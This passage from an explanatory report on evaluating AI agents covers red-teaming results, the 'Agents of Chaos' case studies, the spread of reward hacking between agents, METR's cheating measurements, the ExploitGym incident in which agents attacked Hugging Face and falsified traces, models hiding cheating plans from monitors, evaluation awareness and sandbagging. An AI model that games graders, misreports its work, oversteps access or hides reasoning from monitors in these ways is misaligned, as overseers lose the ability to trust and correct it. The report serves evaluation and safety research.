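The formula predicts too many successes in every row. Some scenarios are probably much harder to break than others, just as an agent fails some tasks on every run. Suppose half the scenarios never break and the other half break 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario succeeds is only 43%.

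A human attacker, however, learns a little from each refusal, and an attack that has worked once may well work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with a limited budget should probably start with attacks that have beaten the strongest models.

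The shop can also limit k by suspending an account after several suspicious requests, although this does little against an attacker who opens new accounts. The risk also depends on which tool the agent uses. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, the same number that was usually enough to compromise it on a graphical interface.

### Six agents, twenty researchers and two weeks

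Competitions confine each attack to a prepared scenario. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues instead let people interact freely with six agents. Each agent ran in the OpenClaw harness on its own virtual machine, with email, Discord, persistent memory and a shell in which it could run almost any command. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6.

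Every agent had an owner. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, and Shapira and colleagues encouraged them to find ways to break them. They report eleven case studies:

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. A secret | A stranger asked Ash to delete an email containing a password. Ash had no tool for that, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported success. The email was still in the online mailbox. |
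| 2. Strangers' orders | Doug and Mira ran commands for people who weren't their owner. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. |
| 3. Private data | Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email. |
| 4. Loops | Ash and Flux, told to answer each other, exchanged messages for at least nine days. |
| 5. Full storage | A stranger blocked the email server with about ten large attachments. The agents didn't warn their owner. |
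| 6. Censorship | Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an "unknown error" from the model's provider. |
| 7. Guilt | Ash had named researchers in public without permission. One of them rejected each apology until Ash erased memories and agreed to leave the server. |
| 8. Impersonation | A researcher took the owner's display name and opened a new private chat. Ash accepted orders to delete its files and hand over administrative access. |
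| 9. Teaching | Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and they solved the problems together. |
| 10. Planted rules | Ash saved a link to a "constitution" that a stranger could edit. It followed the later additions, tried to make other agents shut down and removed people from the server. |
| 11. Defamation | A false owner got Ash to email an invented accusation to all its contacts. |

Case 9 is a success, and case 6 involves a provider rather than an attacker. The other nine include failures beyond prompt injection. Several agents obeyed whoever was speaking to them, and Ash judged what it owed an upset person by what that person demanded. In the first case, Ash's false report made things worse, because anyone who believed the report would have stopped protecting the password.

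The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused to forward a malicious broadcast to other agents, even when the researcher encoded the instructions or put them in an image. It also resisted more than 14 variations on fake system commands. Another agent refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly. Doug recognised that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to Mira and warned Mira, which had already complied with some of them.

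In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, so their method would have failed if the story had been true.

The study's realism helped reveal weaknesses that a prepared scenario would probably miss. Ash had already rejected the false owner in the original channel because the impostor's permanent Discord user number hadn't changed. The same trick worked in a new chat, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. A test limited to one conversation can't reveal this weakness. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent number in the agent's instructions. The shop could similarly take a customer's identity from the login, never from the message.

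But the study can't show how common these failures are, because its designers set out to prove that weaknesses exist and didn't estimate rates or record every failed attempt. They gave the agents unusually wide powers in an early version of the harness, which they upgraded partway through. They tested only two models, and Ash appears in more of the failures than any other agent. Without repeated trials, we can't tell whether that reflects the model or just the attention Ash got.

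### How cheating spreads between agents

In case 10, Ash sent the compromised constitution to another agent without being asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the spread of bad behaviour with the controls that *Agents of Chaos* lacks. Its 17 experiments cover six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of that total used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

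Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer. Its instructions were not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a problem it couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. This is a form of reward hacking, since it earns credit without doing the task properly.

Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their colleagues' code, which was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the record, because in live teams a cheat appears only after somebody has cheated on that problem, and some problems may be more tempting than others.

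Other experiments avoid this difficulty by planting the record. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of Luna agents cheated, up from 44% with none. The share rose by 77 points for GPT-4.1, to 86%, and by 41 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, to 58%. Luna's 44% rate without a planted cheat fits another of Vaid's results. Vaid told 68 lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and didn't get that message, 4 cheated.

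Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat partly because they take its acceptance as permission. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, without changing the cheat itself, cut copying from 96% to 68%. But seeing a cheat also shows agents how to do it, which may be why rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat also cheated.

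Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from one agent by building networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

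Warnings from honest agents helped most before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, but 82% did when it showed that the cheat had already been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. But a study by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't settle which company's models are safest.

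All this evidence comes from programming problems with one broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, it gives testers a good reason to examine agents with other agents as well as alone. If copies of the shop's agent share notes on past cases, a tester could add an entry, marked as approved, in which one copy split a £180 refund into two £90 payments to avoid the £100 limit. The tester would then count how many copies did the same.

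### What a found weakness proves

If a red-teamer gets a shop's agent to send one refund to the wrong card, the shop knows that this configuration of the agent can make that mistake. That is enough to justify a repair, but the shop would need more data to estimate how often the mistake will happen. The trace also shows what the attacker did, so the shop can judge whether a real customer could do the same.

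A failed search for attacks is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Several of Shapira's colleagues tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one of them found the new-chat method. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 coding attempts. By the 3/n rule, that would put its failure rate below 1.5%, but only for independent attacks of the same kind, and attackers can choose another kind. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

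The evidence is stronger when the attackers are skilled, have broad powers and make many varied attempts, so a profile should describe how they attacked the agent as well as what happened. The shop's entry might record that two testers with a customer's access made 400 failed attempts over three days to redirect a refund, and that nobody had yet tried hiding instructions in a courier's email.

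## Agents that game or recognise their tests

An agent can distort its own test results without the outside interference used in red-teaming. It can study its instructions and explore the computer it runs on to work out what is being measured. Because the agent and its grader often run on the same machine, it can sometimes also open the files that determine its score.

This can go wrong in four ways:

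| Case | How it might look in the shop's tests | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The grader counts closed requests, so the agent closes them without paying anybody | Too high |
| Looking up answers | The agent finds the file of expected refunds and copies the sums | Too high |
| Recognising the test | The agent asks for confirmation when the customer's name is Test Customer, and otherwise doesn't bother | Usually too high |
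| Underperforming | The harness lacks a tool the agent needs, or the agent does badly on purpose | Too low |

Looking up answers is close to reward hacking, except that the agent's work may be perfectly good. When Liu and Han's coding agents fetched published fixes from the web, a reviewer could detect it from the traces but not from the code. Looking up answers is not always wrong, since a programmer who finds an existing fix saves her employer money. A tester should therefore state whether the agent may search, and block the network if it may not.

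### How often agents cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set made up mostly of software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could see the scoring code in RE-Bench.

Cheating was still common on long tasks early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary of the report, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. In June, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

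The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which gives agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. Several models from other developers, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of at least 10%.

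These rates depend heavily on the temptations in each test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 trials in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, but it did cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios. Even a low rate can produce many cheats if an agent has enough opportunities. In 1,000 such opportunities, an agent would cheat about eight times at a rate of 0.8% and 41 times at 4.1%.

### How a hacked run moves a score

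METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows as cheating. It flags suspect runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. A run in which the agent cheated normally counts as a failure, but a tester could also count it as a pass or discard it.

Suppose an agent makes 60 runs at one-hour tasks, with 54 honest passes, 6 honest failures and no hacks. It also makes 40 runs at 16-hour tasks, with 8 honest passes, 16 honest failures and 16 hacks. The last column of the table comes from drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

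| Treatment of hacked runs | 1-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | All runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 90% | 20% | 62% | 5.5 hours |
| Discard | 90% | 33% | 74% | 8.2 hours |
| Count as passes | 90% | 60% | 78% | 30 hours |

The overall pass rate changes by 16 points, while the horizon grows more than fivefold. All the hacks are on the long tasks, which largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Discarding the hacked runs overstates the ability of an agent that hacks mainly the tasks it can't do. Counting them as failures may understate an agent's ability, since it might have completed some of those tasks without hacking. The estimate also depends on reviewers finding the hacks. If they missed 4 of the 16, the estimated horizon would be 7.4 hours instead of 5.5.

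This happened on a larger scale with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer (METR, 2026). When METR counted cheating as failure, Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave over 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

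METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Like a pass rate, a cheating rate is therefore specific to the configuration tested, and a profile should report it alongside the score.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into practice software through a specified weakness. About 700 of them ended up attacking a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI.

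Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified weakness. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but agents stuck on these tasks noticed signs of the others in a shared service and set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files during the period under investigation. They divided up the work and persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to risk their own runs in experiments for the group. Most of this effort went into finding a general way to fool the grader.

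The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader, and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' runs. The grader was the main motive for roughly 60, and solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

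The agents knew how to produce answers the grader would accept, but they held back because they expected the grader to read their traces and disqualify any answer reached in the wrong way. They had inferred this check from the paper describing the benchmark, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Only a few considered alerting a person, and none tried. Some saw no easy way to do so, and others reasoned that it wasn't their job.

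The easiest precaution for testers is to confirm that every task has a solution before giving it to an agent, because an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. Testers can also give agents a way to report a broken task and count a correct report as a success. Neither step would guarantee good behaviour, but both would remove some of the pressure to cheat.

Testers also need to try to breach their own isolation rather than assume it works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside partner's mistake had left it connected, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 traces, found only three of the four incidents because it missed a set of runs that also had internet access.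 In a later search of roughly 481 million traces, software picked out 9.2 million with signs of a connection, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

A further precaution is to keep the record of a run where the agent can't alter it. In the OpenAI incident, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 traces that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications the researchers found were obviously trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the material, and they acknowledge that they would have struggled to notice if it had misled them.

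Contact between agents also makes the statistics unreliable. The 3/n rule and the formulas for repeated runs assume that runs are independent, which is false when hundreds of agents share tricks.

Both companies changed their practices. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

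### When the reasoning leaves out the shortcut

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct so much because the agents wrote freely about what they were doing. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of that reasoning, and the investigators suspect this is one reason the agents were open.

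*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* describes an OpenAI experiment in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second model read the first model's written reasoning, and the training penalised any plan to cheat that the second model found. The penalty prevented some cheating, but the first model also learned to cheat without revealing its intention, and the second model could then rarely catch it. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

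This probably happens because a model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and training may reward both equally. More generally, Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalties for cheating sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly.

A plan to cheat in an agent's trace is good evidence of cheating, but the absence of a plan is weak evidence of honesty. A reader should start with the actions, such as which files the agent opened and whether the result works on cases the grader didn't include, and use the reasoning to explain them. It also helps to know whether the developer exposed the model's reasoning to grading pressure during training, though buyers can rarely find out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic disclosed having done this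 "quite a lot".

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness makes tests a poor guide to how agents usually behave, just as an officer in a marked car gets a poor idea of how fast people usually drive because drivers slow down when they see the car. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they recognise a test.

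The size of the error depends on how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose the shop's agent skips a required confirmation in 1% of the conversations it believes are tests and 10% of the others. If it recognises 60% of the shop's test conversations, the shop will measure a skip rate of 4.6%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the true rate in real conversations is about 9.6%, more than twice as high.

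Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often the model mentions it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo found far fewer such mentions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. The count can't show whether Sol is worse at recognising tests or recognises them without saying so. When METR evaluated the same model, it saw substantial reasoning about the test environment.

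Comparing runs in which the agent mentions a test with those in which it doesn't only partly solves the problem. Obvious tests may also contain cruder temptations, so the two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's awareness of being tested. The shop would do better to build test conversations from real ones, with ordinary names and untidy details, and change only one suspicious feature at a time.

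An agent that mistakes a real situation for a test can also be dangerous. In the four misconfigured evaluations, Claude's instructions described a simulation, but the systems it entered were real. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real would be unsafe whenever it made this mistake.

Sol's open cheating somewhat reassured METR, because monitoring that catches ordinary misconduct would probably catch worse. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to escape detection. By that reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% might mean that it misbehaves less or that it is better at avoiding detection. Testers can make progress on this by measuring how many hacks their reviewers catch. If they plant hacks in 50 traces and the reviewers find 48, a clean result from those reviewers is some evidence that there were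 no hacks, at least none like the planted ones.

### Doing worse than it could

Testers cause most underperformance. An agent may lack a working tool or run out of tokens, and its score then reflects the limits of the set-up. METR tries to correct such failures before its main runs. Even a model's developer sometimes fails to draw out its full ability. Mowshowitz reports that when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically, it drew out so little of the model's ability that the company lost confidence in the result.

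Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score can lead a developer to use lighter safeguards. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 traces from such tests for sandbagging and refusals. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this check relies on Opus 4.6 stating its plan in its visible reasoning. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Mowshowitz expects that to stop being true just when it becomes important, and the experiment by Baker and colleagues gives this worry some support.

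A tester can check for sandbagging without relying on the agent to admit it by running the same tasks with and without a note that a high score will lead to tighter restrictions. Clearly lower scores with the note would suggest that the agent is responding to the consequences, provided the note doesn't confuse it. Similar scores would be weaker evidence against sandbagging, because the agent might suspect the purpose of both versions.

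### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These doubts all affect a developer's argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its alignment tests make unknown severe misalignment unlikely. The first claim could be wrong if a model sandbagged, and the second if it recognised tests and behaved well only during them. The report lists stronger hidden abilities and more common evaluation awareness among its limitations.

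Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the report's public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

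An argument that relies on models' limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. The conclusion about July's models therefore doesn't automatically apply to their successors, even if the successors score better on every alignment test.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and no conclusion changed during its checks.

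### The developers' side and the new access

Developers can fairly answer that much of this evidence exists because they disclosed it. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back twice to examine more data, and Anthropic published its own account of the four misconfigured evaluations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors, in its filing for a share sale, that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that grade them, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment. Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Developers also have a legitimate reason to redact some details, since competitors read these reports.

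Anthropic has since given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR has also used an unusual degree of access to study another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

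Outsiders disagree about how useful the new access is. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist John Strand welcomes it as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell, another specialist, replies that six people can't audit a company like this and will have to leave much of its material unread. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the work on AI research, and that evaluators still depend on companies for access.

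That dependence can influence what evaluators write. Wijk and colleagues say that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. Buyers reading an outside evaluation should check what the evaluators could see and who could stop them from publishing.

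## Trials on real work

Another way to judge an agent is to give it work that somebody needs done and let that person decide whether the result is good enough. The request is real, so the agent has less reason to suspect a test. A fault that an automatic grader would miss may still bother the person who has to use the work.

Trials on real work have three main designs. An employer can grade an agent's work against the standard it sets for its staff. A client, or a stand-in, can decide whether to accept a finished project. Researchers can also let people use AI on randomly selected tasks and compare the results with the rest of their work. The shop's owners might mark an agent's monthly report on returns as they would a clerk's, or compare an agent's product brochure with one they had bought from a freelancer. They could also let clerks use the agent on randomly chosen days and compare the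 number of requests settled with other days. The first two designs measure what an agent can do alone, and the third measures how much it helps the people who use it.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's trials began in February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his job over to the best agents of the time. The agents failed all of his tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat this as models improve.

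By October, Epoch had expanded this to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would require of an employee, and an agent's score is the share of items its work meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

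Hong and colleagues regard a score of 65% as a failure because Epoch would reject or send back work of that quality from a person. Agents may also be meeting the easier items, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone would have had to check the set-up to discover that the finding was worthless.

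Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks lowers the average score, so a flat average from one round to the next wouldn't prove that models had stopped improving.

Epoch published another round in November, with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In the hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

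On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agent that reviews its own drafts may approve their faults.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* offers an explanation for Astra's lower score. He finds that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and that it is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Such a model would do better on benchmarks than on office work. This is one writer's impression, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

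Epoch's trial is small. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's, two tasks going from no credit to full marks would move a model's average by 18 points, which is more than the gap between Fable and Astra. The tasks also come from a single research organisation with its own taste in charts and prose. An employee whose first draft misses a rubric item usually gets to fix it. In METR's study of code review, experts also rejected some work by people, so Epoch's standard would be more informative if its employees' first drafts were scored too.

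### Assignments from 55 fields

A much larger trial comes from the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Yiyou Sun, a core author, told PYMNTS in *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* that the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark that more than 250 industry experts helped build. The team used the US government's classification of occupations to choose 55 fields of non-physical work across 13 industry groups, then collected over 1,000 long tasks with verifiable outcomes. The collection is still growing, and The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports more than 1,500 tasks.

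PYMNTS reports that agents completed about one task in four, but an average over all the tasks hides how much worse they did on the hardest tier. There, common combinations of model and harness fully passed less than 1% of tasks on average, and the Berkeley centre later reported that every leading agent it had tested, including Claude Fable 5, scored 0%.

The newer models rank differently here than they do at Epoch. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's comparison, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a measure that gives partial credit, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Astra's score covers 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. The missing tasks could explain some of the difference in scores, but probably not why the order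 is the reverse of Epoch's.

The kind of work may be a better explanation. Berkeley's tasks have outcomes that a grader can verify, whereas Epoch's staff also judged whether a research idea was worth pursuing and whether a chart was clear. METR found a similar divide between checkable work and work that needs judgment. A company choosing between the two models would therefore learn more from testing both on a few of its own tasks than from either ranking. If its work is easy to check, Astra's low price is a strong reason to choose it, since the company could pay for many attempts and keep one that passes.

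### Projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients have already paid professionals to do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. One project requires a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements.

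Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety compare each agent's files with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. No client receives the files, so the evaluators have to judge what a client would accept.

These were the leading results in July 2026, with the number of projects worked out from the percentages:

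| Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the index began | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 of 240 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |

The top rate rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Fable 5 attempted fewer projects because the US government restricted access to the model before testing finished. Even if it had failed the 22 projects it didn't attempt, its rate would have been 14.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher. But newer models don't always do better than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was only 1.25% (3 projects), well below those of some older systems.

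A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article broke down the failures in the index's early results. Work below a professional standard accounted for 45.6% of them, and incomplete or malformed files for 35.7%. These problems need different fixes because a harness could check that every requested file exists and opens, but judging whether a ring looks elegant takes more than a simple check.

The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI judges, which ranked the newest models correctly but were far too generous. The AI judge's pass rate was almost three times the human one for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times for Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model itself was still flawed. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect its geometry, a kind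 of task that agents do badly. ShellBench's judge, by contrast, could read most of the files it was grading, and people confirmed nearly all the passes they checked. A tester should therefore ask whether an AI judge can examine the work properly before trusting its pass rate.

Agents with an automation rate of 16% may still be useful on the other 84% of projects. A freelancer might keep an agent's floor plan and redo the pictures, but the index doesn't measure the time saved, which can only be measured by having people do the work.

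### People working with and without AI

In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down the experienced open-source developers who took part. METR randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suit it, and the comparison would have partly measured their choices.

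That result is now out of date. METR reported in early 2026 that newer data suggested a material speed-up, but that the method had become unreliable because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk doing it by hand. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

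An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If she withholds the five that suit AI from a study, the study will find no saving.

METR's other difficulty is that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents at nine and all three tasks are ready at noon. Each task took three hours, which may be no quicker than doing it by hand, but she has finished three in a morning. A measure based on time per task doesn't capture this gain. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers at OpenAI had at least four agents working at the same time, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

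METR has since tried comparing costs instead of times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

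This still measures agents working alone. METR says that comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. Surveys are easier. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have its latest internal model or a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. Of the 28, 27 chose the latest model. The answers show that researchers value the model highly, but they don't measure how much time it saves them.

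The shop is in a better position than METR because its owners can decide when clerks use the agent. They could pick those days at random and count all the requests settled, including corrections made later. Counting each day's total output would also deal with parallel work.

### Success by task length inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies now publish data on how often agents succeed at tasks their own researchers needed done. OpenAI released its first set in September 2026. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence that the agent had succeeded or failed. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but agents often needed help. In more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours,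 a person intervened at least once.

According to OpenAI's November update, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its update that were reported in the Russian article and in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Some rows are broad categories that may overlap with narrower ones.

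| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
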